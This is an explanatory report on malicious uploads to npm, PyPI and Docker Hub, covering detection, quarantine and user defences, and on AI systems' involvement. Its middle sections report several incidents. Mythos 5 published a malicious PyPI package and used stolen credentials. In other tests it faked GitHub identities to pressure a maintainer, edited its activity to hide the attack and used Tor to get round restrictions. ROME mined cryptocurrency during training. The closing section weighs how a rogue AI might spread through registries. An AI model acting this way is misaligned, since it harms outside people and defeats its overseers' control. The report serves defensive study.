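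Recent cases suggest that attacks on popular packages are now often detected within hours, partly because security companies scan new releases automatically. Removal is less consistent. When Socket published its findings on 67 malicious npm packages from a North Korean campaign, 27 were still available. The ten imitation packages and function-flag show that an obscure package can still last for months or years, as some did in the older studies.

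### Uploads that nobody found

All these averages leave out malicious uploads that nobody has found, so the uploads that have survived longest may be missing from the data. A study of Docker Hub that ended in 2024 would probably have left out Flare's 64 images, which account for the longest exposure window in the table.

The same problem can make detection appear to speed up when it hasn't. Ohm and colleagues last updated their sample on January 27, 2020. A package published in November 2019 could be included only if someone reported it within about three months, while one from November 2015 could have gone undetected for four years and still been included. The newest packages in such a sample will therefore seem to have short lives. A fair comparison would measure the share of each year's packages found within, for example, 90 days, though it would still leave out packages that nobody ever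 found.

The number of missing packages could be large. Of the 651 packages in the larger collection, 312 had already been reported by other people. The team found the other 339 by scanning more than a million packages, so a single scan more than doubled the known total. Most of the new finds were on RubyGems, where the scan raised the number of known cases from 15 to 306. It added only 41 on npm, which already had 230.

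## Who finds malicious uploads, and what do they miss?

npm scans new packages for malware before anyone can install them. PyPI depends mostly on security researchers and ordinary users to report malicious packages, and Docker Hub seems to depend on reports too. These checks work best on malware that resembles something already known or that acts as soon as someone installs it.

### npm's scan

GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) explains that npm's automatic scan usually takes about five minutes, but sometimes 15 or more. npm then publishes the package, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. The publisher of a blocked package may get a notice and a chance to appeal.

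npm was already scanning packages before July 2026, when it announced this change. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* quotes a GitHub engineer, Zachary Steindler, who wrote in April that npm scanned every version of every package. Steindler said that hundreds of new packages contained malicious code each day, and that a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. Even a 1% rate of false alarms, he explained, would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. But users could install a package while all this was going on.

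OpenSourceMalware welcomes the change but doubts that the scanner has improved. npm has not published a catch rate, and five minutes leaves little time to run a package and watch what it does. OpenSourceMalware predicts that the scan will stop known malware and crude theft but miss code that waits before acting. It also argues that npm must now be blocking some packages automatically, because people could not review hundreds of detections a day within five minutes each. This is probably right, though npm can still hold doubtful cases for human review.

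The early results are mixed. On August 4, a week after the announcement, malicious versions of keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache began stealing credentials during installation. The three packages have more than 500 million weekly downloads in total, according to Raj's *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*, and the same malware spread to hundreds of others. A scanner should find install-time malware more easily than most malware, but npm gave no start date for the new system, so it may not have covered these releases. A later failure was the MALFEX package imgdecode, which appeared on September 30 and was still available in mid-October.

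### Reports and quarantine on PyPI

PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Its newest upload checks cover file formats and disposable email addresses, not malware. To find malware, PyPI works with security researchers who scan new packages and report what they find.

Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against malicious packages. Their systems download new uploads, scan the code and sometimes install the packages on an isolated machine to see what they do. One such scanner ran the malicious package that an AI model published on PyPI in 2026.

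Ordinary users can report malware too. They once had to send an email, but PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) announced a button on each project's page. Only logged-in users see it, which helps PyPI track reports and prevent abuse.

PyPI administrators who received a report used to have one main option, deleting the project, which is very hard to undo. Since August 2024 they have also been able to quarantine a project. Nobody can then install it with the usual tools, its owner can't change it, and an administrator can restore it if the report was wrong. *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports roughly 140 quarantined projects after about five months. Administrators had restored only one, whose owner had broken the rules by making its code unreadable and then fixed the problem.

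PyPI had only one full-time security employee at the time, so malware could stay up overnight or through a weekend. PyPI therefore planned to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports. One proposal required reports from two trusted researchers, or from one researcher and one ordinary user.

Some form of automatic quarantine was working by March 2026, when attackers put credential stealers into LiteLLM, a popular library for using AI models, and Telnyx, a library for a phone and messaging service. PyPI published the times for both:

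| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total | How the quarantine happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min | PyPI acted after 13 reports from users |
| Telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min | automatically, after reports from trusted researchers |

The automatic quarantine took longer than the other quarantine, perhaps because the system had to wait for another credible report. Automation is likely to save more time when the administrators are asleep.

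Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in those two and a half hours. PyPI compared this with the library's normal traffic and estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching whatever version was newest.

PyPI's small team received over 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. These times start when somebody files a report, so they leave out the period before anyone notices the package. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) mentions a package that stole keys for Amazon's cloud and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

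After a malicious upload is discovered, people can use public advisories to learn what to look for on their own machines. For example, OSV's *MAL-2026-15877* (2026) combines findings from Amazon's scanner and GitHub on the npm package btree-time-index, and warns that any computer with the package should be considered fully compromised. Advisories don't help with packages they don't cover, and those for the MALFEX packages were incomplete.

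PyPI also publishes a "quarantined" label that installers and mirrors can read automatically. This could keep some mirrors from offering packages that PyPI has withdrawn, if their operators use the label.

### CHASE, an AI detector

CHASE is a malware detector for Python packages, built by Toda and Mori from several small, openly available language models. It works like this:

1. A "supervisor" model reads the package's code and plans an investigation.
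2. A second model decodes any hidden parts and can run suspicious fragments in isolation.
3. A third looks up web addresses found in the code and fetches whatever the package would have downloaded.
4. The supervisor revises its plan as results come in, then writes a report with a verdict.

Toda and Mori tested it on 500 known malicious packages and 2,500 recent packages that they took to be harmless. They ran two existing detectors on the same collection:

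| Detector | Malicious packages found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CHASE | 98.4% | 2 (0.08%) |
| MalGuard | 92.2% | about 13 (0.5%) |
| GuardDog | 85.4% | 206 (8.2%) |

CHASE didn't label any of the malicious packages as benign. It failed to flag eight because their analyses exceeded a 20-minute time limit, but it classified all eight correctly within two more tries.

The difference in false alarms matters because PyPI receives so many files. Its users published 3.9 million in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. Checking each file separately would produce around 880 false alarms a day at GuardDog's rate and about nine at CHASE's. PyPI gets five or six malware reports a day, so its staff could probably deal with nine more, but not with 880.

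Computing power doesn't look like a serious obstacle either. CHASE took a median of four and a half minutes per package but analysed ten at once on a single graphics processor. At that speed, about four of them could keep up with every file uploaded to PyPI.

The 98.4% figure probably overstates how well CHASE detects brand-new malware. All 500 malicious packages came from a public collection, and CHASE can search the web and consult VirusTotal, where other people may already have flagged the addresses these packages use. In Toda and Mori's example, seven security vendors had flagged one of these addresses. A careful attacker's new upload would use addresses that nobody had flagged yet.

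CHASE reads only the code that runs during installation or when a program first loads the package. Toda and Mori cite an estimate that 87.6% of malicious packages act at one of these points, so CHASE could miss the other 12.4%. The test couldn't measure how many it misses well, because every package in the test had to contain both files that CHASE starts from.

### Do container images get the same scrutiny?

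Docker Hub appears to check new images for malware less closely than npm checks packages. Responding to a report from the security company JFrog, Docker (2024) announced that it had removed millions of malicious repositories. About 3 million repositories contained no images, only descriptions meant to lure people to harmful websites, so removing this spam had no effect on miners.

The announcement also gives an email address for security reports and says that Docker removes repositories once it confirms they are malicious. It doesn't describe a malware scan that every new image has to pass.

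Prevasio, Sysdig and Liu's team had all examined files inside Docker Hub's image layers in one-off surveys, years before Morag wrote that, as far as Flare knows, nobody scans them. Taken literally, Morag's claim is wrong. Flare also has a reason to stress the gap in scanning, because it sells access to its own search. But if anyone had been scanning thoroughly, it would be hard to explain how Flare found 64 miners by searching for "xmrig" more than four years after their upload.

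The attack on Trivy, the security scanner, suggests that Docker can be slow to learn of malware even in a well-known project. Attackers first uploaded an altered Trivy image on March 19, 2026. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, deleted the last of the malicious images at 01:26 UTC on March 23, but Docker didn't learn of them until around 08:00.

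Docker argues that a scanner would have had no reason to flag these images, because the attackers had stolen publishing credentials instead of exploiting a flaw in Trivy's code. That is true of vulnerability scanners, which compare software with a list of known flaws. But the images contained a program that stole passwords and keys, and a malware scanner might have recognised it.

### Pinning

Registries miss some malicious uploads, so users need their own defences. One is pinning, which means always requesting the same version of a package or image.

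The Trivy attackers took advantage of users who didn't pin images by digest. They pointed the "latest" tag at a malicious image on March 19, did it again on March 20 after Aqua's first cleanup, and did it with new images on March 22. Anyone who pulled "latest" while it pointed to one of these images got the malware, but pinning the digest of an earlier, clean image kept users safe.

The damage also spread to PyPI. LWN's *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days* explains that LiteLLM and Telnyx used Trivy in their automated workflows through a movable reference. The Trivy attack exposed a publishing token, which led to malicious releases of both packages.

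But a pinned image can still be unsafe. Someone who first pinned Trivy during the attack could have pinned a malicious version, and pinning also delays security fixes.

Python users who pin only a version number get weaker protection, because a project can add new files to a version it has already released. LWN reports that PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. A lock file that records each file's hash, which works like a digest, also protects users during those first 14 days.

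### Waiting a few days

Another defence is to wait before installing new versions, so that other people can find any malware first. PyPI gives three days as an example, and the Python installers pip and uv can both apply such a delay automatically. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026. GitHub also offers companies a firewall that can block known malware and brand-new versions (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*).

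Waiting three days before installing new releases would have protected users from the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx, axios and ua-parser-js, which were all removed within hours. It doesn't protect them from a malicious package that goes unnoticed for months.

Waiting can also leave a known security hole open, so Dependabot makes an exception for security updates. Someone who sets a delay in pip has to find those updates separately and install them by hand.

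*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a growing debate among developers over such delays. If everyone waited, automated scanners would still check new releases right away, which addresses much of the worry that nobody would be left to discover the malware. But LiteLLM's users sent PyPI 13 reports, and some discoveries would probably come later without early users.

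### Provenance attestations

Users can also check a package's provenance attestation, the signed record of how it was built. As the Ultralytics case showed, this check can expose an upload made with a stolen token but not a release from a hijacked build system. In June 2026 an attacker hijacked the build system of the software company Red Hat.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account the attacker had taken over through a malicious code editor extension. On May 29, the attacker used this account to add malicious code to Red Hat projects. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) reports that the changes skipped the usual review. On June 1, Red Hat's own build system produced and published packages containing a credential stealer.

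The attestations on these packages were valid because Red Hat's system had built them. The SANS Internet Storm Center counts at least 32 packages and roughly 90 or more malicious versions, with about 80,000 weekly downloads in total.

Red Hat found no compromised versions in its products. It had not released a new version of the affected website during the attack. Its publishing process also removes install scripts, which would have limited the damage where attestations could not.

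After the Trivy attack, Docker recommended checking attestations. But the attackers had also used the project's build system, so attestations might not have exposed those images either.

### Malware that waits until someone uses it

Some malware from late 2026 avoided installation checks by doing nothing during installation. In September, The Hacker News reported on indexed-btree, an npm package that imitated a real library for keeping data in order. Its malicious code was part of an ordinary function and ran only when an application used that function, so npm 12's block on install scripts didn't stop it.

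indexed-btree has millions of recorded downloads, though these counts have the same problems as other npm figures. The campaign may also have brought in 109 ETH (about €231,000 in cryptocurrency). npm has since removed the package and ten others from the same operation.

The Hacker News presents indexed-btree as a sign that attackers are adapting to npm 12, but the dates make this less clear. The attacker first uploaded the package on June 18, and npm 12 came out on July 8, according to Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*. The attacker could have reacted to npm's advance notice. However, @0xengine/xmlrpc had already avoided install scripts in 2023, so the technique is older than the new rule, even if the rule makes it more attractive.

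A group of eight PyPI packages was harder to detect. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes research by the security company Island, which dates the campaign to September 25. The packages stayed inactive until they detected signs that they were part of a real developer's project, so a scanner that tested one by itself detected nothing wrong.

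The attacker had also split the malware between pairs of packages published from different accounts. Detectors that read one package at a time, probably including CHASE, would have trouble detecting it. If PyPI removes only one package in a pair, the attacker can pair the other with a new package.

Scanners could test each new upload alongside the few packages that most developers use, which is closer to how a real project would run it. They can't test every combination, because PyPI hosts nearly 640,000 packages, which makes about 200 billion possible pairs.

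### Why miners are easier to notice

A miner earns money only while it runs, so it keeps producing signs of its presence. It keeps the processor busy, as Ultralytics users noticed, raises the cloud bill, and stays connected to a mining pool, either directly or through another server. By contrast, a credential stealer can finish in seconds and never run again, and a program that only waits for instructions uses almost no computing power.

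Miners can hide some of these signs, but unlike quiet payloads, they can lose income by doing so. The miner in @0xengine/xmlrpc stopped whenever the user returned and earned nothing during those pauses.

Noticing a miner doesn't always get it removed from the registry. The owner of a hacked server may delete the container without asking where the image came from, or without telling Docker. This may be why Flare's 64 images lasted so long despite containing such a conspicuous type of malware.

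Counts of discovered malware therefore probably overstate the share of miners. Sonatype classified 4% of the malicious packages it found in late 2025 as miners. If miners were twice as likely to be found as other malware, their true share would be about 2%. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real ratio.

Quiet malware is also the most likely to be missing from the figures for how long uploads survive. It could easily last longer than the typical miner, as did the package that stole Amazon keys for more than three and a half years. The known cases are only a minimum for how much quiet malware the registries have contained.

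## What have AI systems already done with package registries and mining?

In 2026 an AI model published malware on PyPI during a security test that had gone wrong. Another model had already mined cryptocurrency during its own training without being asked to. No AI model is known to have spread a miner through a registry.

### The malicious PyPI package

AI companies often test how well a new model can hack by giving it a capture-the-flag exercise. The model has to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Anthropic ran one of these exercises with its Claude Mythos 5 model on systems built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed let it reach the internet. The usual filters against hacking were also off so that the test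 could measure the model's full abilities.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from September, describe what followed:

1. Mythos 5 found a document that told the made-up company's employees to install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI.
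2. It decided to publish a malicious package under the name and wait for the company's simulated machines to install it.
3. It spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email address.
4. It published three versions of the package on the real PyPI.
5. Fifteen machines outside the exercise installed the package. One of them, which belonged to a security company, leaked its credentials to the model.
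6. Mythos 5 used the credentials to get into the company's live database.
7. It was preparing a second malicious package when the session timed out.

PyPI's sign-up checks slowed Mythos 5 down a lot. It chose its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400, about 70% of the run later. The runs in Anthropic's reports took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so at an even pace the delay would have been at least seven hours. A person with a phone and an email address could probably have opened an account in minutes.

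PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after it had been available for roughly an hour. By comparison, PyPI took two and a half hours to quarantine the hijacked LiteLLM library in March. PyPI's automatic quarantine relies on reports from trusted researchers, so some of the companies whose scanners ran the package may also have prompted its removal, but Anthropic doesn't describe how the removal worked.

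### Who ran the package

By September, Anthropic believed that the "15 real systems" mentioned in the July report all belonged to security vendors that were checking new packages for malware. The package therefore has no known victims among ordinary developers.

Real developers were unlikely to download the package, because only a document in a made-up company's network told people to install it. By contrast, people already used LiteLLM, and its malicious versions had about 47,000 downloads an hour.

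The 15 installs still did some damage, because one scanner gave the model access to a real company's data. Scanners run suspicious code, so they should hold no credentials worth stealing, but Anthropic thinks this company's scanner treated PyPI packages as safe to install.

Anthropic found the PyPI incident only when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic soon found two other incidents as well, which involved different Claude models and targets. The incidents affected three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by its July report, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic has not said whether the security company was one of the two.

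So PyPI dealt with the package within an hour, but the break-in that followed may have gone unnoticed until Anthropic read the transcript.

### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic called the three incidents "closer to" an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). According to the prompt, there was no internet access. Exercises like this also often include realistic details to measure what a model could do in real settings, so a realistic-looking target was not clear evidence that it was real.

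The model's written reasoning seemed to support this interpretation. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then dismissed this concern. It didn't recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign that somebody had staged them. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

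In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. It now saw two faults in the model, biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

Anthropic based the new reading on several experiments:

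- **Evidence out of context.** Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run by itself. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly done so for about 1%.
- **Questions during the run.** The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did.
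- **Edited evidence.** Just before the model committed to the plan, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of reruns in which it said so from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way.
- **A plain statement.** When the system's output said outright that a server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it instead.

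The first result is less damning than it looks. The prompt had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies saw each output without the preceding context. Even an unbiased reader would lean towards "simulation" after being told there was no internet access, though perhaps less strongly.

The edited-evidence experiment is harder to explain away, because the model's behaviour hardly changed even though its stated view changed a great deal. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet was real. However, the plain statement did make a difference, so the model cannot have been completely indifferent to real harm.

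Momentum seems to be part of the explanation. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic also checked the model's internal activity for unspoken doubts about the simulation and found some signs of them, but considers this evidence inconclusive.

The misconfiguration explains how Mythos 5 could reach PyPI, but not why the model kept going after noticing signs that PyPI was real, so the September reading seems better.

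Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the model, although it has published the transcript for others to check. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The first agreement lasted eight weeks and covered transcripts and interviews with staff. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers were getting the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's employees. METR doesn't seem to have published any findings on the PyPI incident yet.

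### Fake accounts on GitHub

The same model targeted a real open-source project in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. This time AISI deliberately gave the model internet access so that it could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of these runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

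In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a public project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake accounts to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

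This attack could have affected many more people than the PyPI package did, because a change to an established project reaches its existing users, as happened with Ultralytics.

The model's behaviour in AISI's test was also more deceptive than in the PyPI incident, where Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour in the test to be severe because of the fake identities.

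AISI discovered the attack on the morning of July 28, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor. The model had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests.

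The test may have encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could solve the task only by breaking its limits. But AISI notes that the model also broke them in some runs where it had everything it needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, looked for what would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The AISI team took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

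They then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It attacked anyway in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

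### How often models do this in simulations

Both organisations have since tried to reproduce the behaviour in fully simulated environments. In Anthropic's version of the exercise, the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 varied scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

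| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored about 30% in one test and 1% or less in the other. Anthropic's exercise gave the models no legitimate way to succeed and covered several kinds of harm, including attacks on outside websites, while AISI's figure covers only the delivery of malicious code. The rates evidently depend heavily on the set-up, so they are more useful for comparing models within one test than for predicting how a model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where the model isn't told to carry out a cyberattack.

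It is also unclear how much the newer Claude models have really improved, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The newer models were much more likely to suspect that AISI was testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs.

In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might attack less often if the targets seemed real. Similarly, the newer Claude models in Anthropic's test took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated.

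GPT-5.5's score of zero shouldn't count as restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't carry out an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up because it couldn't get an email or GitHub account. The other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

### ROME's mining

ROME is a model for programming and other multi-step computer tasks, developed by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, briefly describes the mining. It happened during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and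 some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning across several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with the training logs, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. The team concluded that ROME had diverted some of its graphics processors from training to mining. ROME had also opened a connection to an outside address that could have given someone there access to the machine, and none of its prompts included instructions to mine or to open the connection.

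The paper describes these actions as instrumental side effects of training the model to use tools on its own. "Instrumental" suggests that the mining served some further aim, such as money or computing power, but the paper doesn't identify one or say where any coins went. The model may instead have stumbled on mining while trying out commands, with nothing in the training to discourage it. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

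Mythos 5's search for cryptocurrency is clearer evidence of a motive, even though it didn't mine any. It was looking for money to buy a phone number, which was a step towards finishing its task. A model could have the same reason to mine if it needed to pay for something and had processors available.

ROME's mining was also fairly easy to detect because, like ordinary mining, it produced recognisable network traffic. The team learned of it from the firewall, not from the training results. This worked because ROME was running on company servers that were closely monitored, unlike many of the exposed machines that cryptojackers use.

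Checking a model's written reasoning can be a less reliable way to catch this kind of behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that do this after a run, and they would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's argument that the internet was simulated misled them as well as the model. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

### Copying and persistence

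None of these models is known to have tried to copy itself or to use a registry to keep access to other people's machines. Mythos 5 published its package to steal credentials that would help it find the flag, and Anthropic found no sign that it had a goal beyond the exercise.

Models did leave things behind by other routes. In another incident in Anthropic's reports, an unreleased research model put a remote-control script on an outside company's machine while looking for its flag. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped the attack. ROME's outside connection could also have given someone a way back into the server, though the paper doesn't report that anyone used it for this.

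One agent in AISI's test left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these, so the accounts stayed in use after the run that created them ended. The agents used the accounts only to work on the exercise, and AISI and GitHub have since removed what the agents left behind.

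## Could software supply chains give a rogue AI wide, low-visibility placement?

A full copy of a capable AI model would be hard to spread through container images or package registries, because most machines that install packages have too little memory or are shut down within minutes. A small program that calls a model running elsewhere could spread as easily as a miner, but whoever hosts the model could block the program's access. No AI is known to have spread itself through a registry, so both judgements are based on criminal campaigns and laboratory tests.

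Wide, quiet placement has five requirements, and the three kinds of program meet them to different degrees:

| Requirement | Miner | Full AI model | Small program that calls a model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: the code gets onto many machines | probably thousands in the largest campaigns | harder, because of the size of the download | as easy as for a miner |
| Execution: it starts without the owner's decision | common | possible by the same methods | possible by the same methods |
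| Suitable hardware | almost any processor | a lot of memory, preferably a graphics processor | almost any processor |
| Dwell time: it keeps running | potentially months or years on neglected servers | probably shorter, since it takes up more of the machine | potentially long, while the model stays available |
| Low visibility | fair, though a busy processor gives it away | poor | good on the machine, poor at the model's host |

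### Why it might work

An attacker can reach many machines quickly. The hijacked LiteLLM versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in two and a half hours. If build machines made up the same share of downloads as in the Ultralytics data, about 14,000 of those downloads went to other machines, though repeat downloads and mirrors would lower the number of distinct machines. PyPI's quarantine left those machines infected, so a rogue AI would need only a small fraction of their owners to overlook the infection.

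A more patient attacker could use obscure uploads, some of which have stayed available for years. Uploaded code often runs automatically, even though npm 12 now blocks most install scripts.

AI systems may also be better than human criminals at the slow work of making a project look trustworthy. The attacker behind @0xengine/xmlrpc kept one working package going for a year. An AI system could maintain hundreds, each under its own convincing persona. Checking a known offender's other uploads has been an efficient way to find malware, but it would then uncover much less. Mythos 5 has already created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer, though the maintainer rejected its change.

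A rogue AI could target machines with graphics processors by imitating or hijacking machine-learning software, but this would help less than one might expect. Only about one in eight recorded runs of the malicious version of Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, took place on services that offer graphics processors.

### Coding agents and invented package names

AI coding agents increasingly install packages themselves. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested how carefully these agents check what they install. They tampered with a Python project's instructions so that following them would install the wrong package, a version with known flaws, or a package from an untrusted source, then asked each agent to set up the project.

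The agents caught obvious misspellings in nearly every run but sometimes accepted a plausible alternative spelling. Almost all of the agents installed packages from untrusted sources. Detection also depended on the harness, the program that connects a model to a computer and decides which commands need approval. In one scenario, changing only the harness reduced detection from 10 out of 10 runs to 9 out of 30.

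These tests used agents that could install software without asking, and several harnesses ran with their approval prompts turned off. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that at lower levels of autonomy, a developer must still choose to install a package. This helps only if the developer considers the choice. Bagmar and Saraf got better results from automatically checking each package's name, source and version before installation, which closed most of the gap.

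AI agents already make many dependency choices in real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with publicly known security flaws 2.46% of the time, more often than humans did. A known security flaw isn't malware, so this is only indirect evidence that agents would install a malicious package.

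AI models also recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers one of these invented names and waits for a user to follow the recommendation. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers included at least one invented package. A 2024 study that used the same questions found average rates per mention of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open model in the newer test did much better than the earlier open models.

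All five models invented the same 104 package names, which would let an attacker reach users of several AI companies with one package. But an average name came up only about once per 7,700 answers (2,699 mentions in total for all 104). Ten million similar questions would produce around 1,300 mentions of an average name, and only some of those would lead to an installation. To get wide reach this way, an attacker would have to register many names or find an unusually popular one.

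Few people seem to be exploiting this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) became real packages within six months, and one of those is known to have contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others. An AI system could register far more, but the registries can block names in advance. After Churilov reported an earlier list, PyPI's security team said its rules left 41 of those names open to registration.

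*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small local models already exist on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes. This result seems very different from Churilov's because that study left out any name that already had a package when the model mentioned it, and those are the names *Names Can Hurt* warns about. In both studies, the models had no way to look packages up. An agent that checks the registry would notice a missing package, but it might mistake one that an attacker had just registered for a legitimate one.

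### Why it would probably fail

A registry can stop nearly all new installations of a malicious package by removing or quarantining it, although outside mirrors may keep copies. When attackers added malware to Python packages from the AI company Mistral and from Guardrails AI in May 2026, PyPI quarantined both projects in full, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages*. A rogue AI that used a registry to replace lost machines would depend on an organisation that wanted to remove it.

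Hijacked versions of popular packages tend to disappear within hours because their wide reach attracts attention. An unknown package avoids most of this attention because few people use it, and its downloads may come mainly from scanners. Anthropic reports that only 15 systems installed Mythos 5's package, and one of them leaked credentials for a security vendor's database.

Even a successful hijack puts most copies of the code on build machines, which last for minutes and usually have no graphics processor. A credential stealer can finish its work in that time, but a rogue AI would have to move elsewhere at once to keep running.

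Losing machines disrupts a cryptomining operation less than it disrupts a large AI model spread over several machines. Each mining machine earns independently, so an operator who loses a tenth of them loses about a tenth of the income. The model may stop entirely when one of its machines fails.

Removing a malicious package or image from a registry helps prevent new installations, but it does little about copies already installed. How much a rogue AI could gain therefore depends on whether it could reach many long-lived machines before anyone noticed.

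### Have wide reach and long exposure ever gone together?

Worms have had the widest reach in the shortest time. A registry worm steals a package maintainer's credentials, publishes infected versions of that person's other packages, and repeats the process with whoever installs them. The best-known family is Shai-Hulud.

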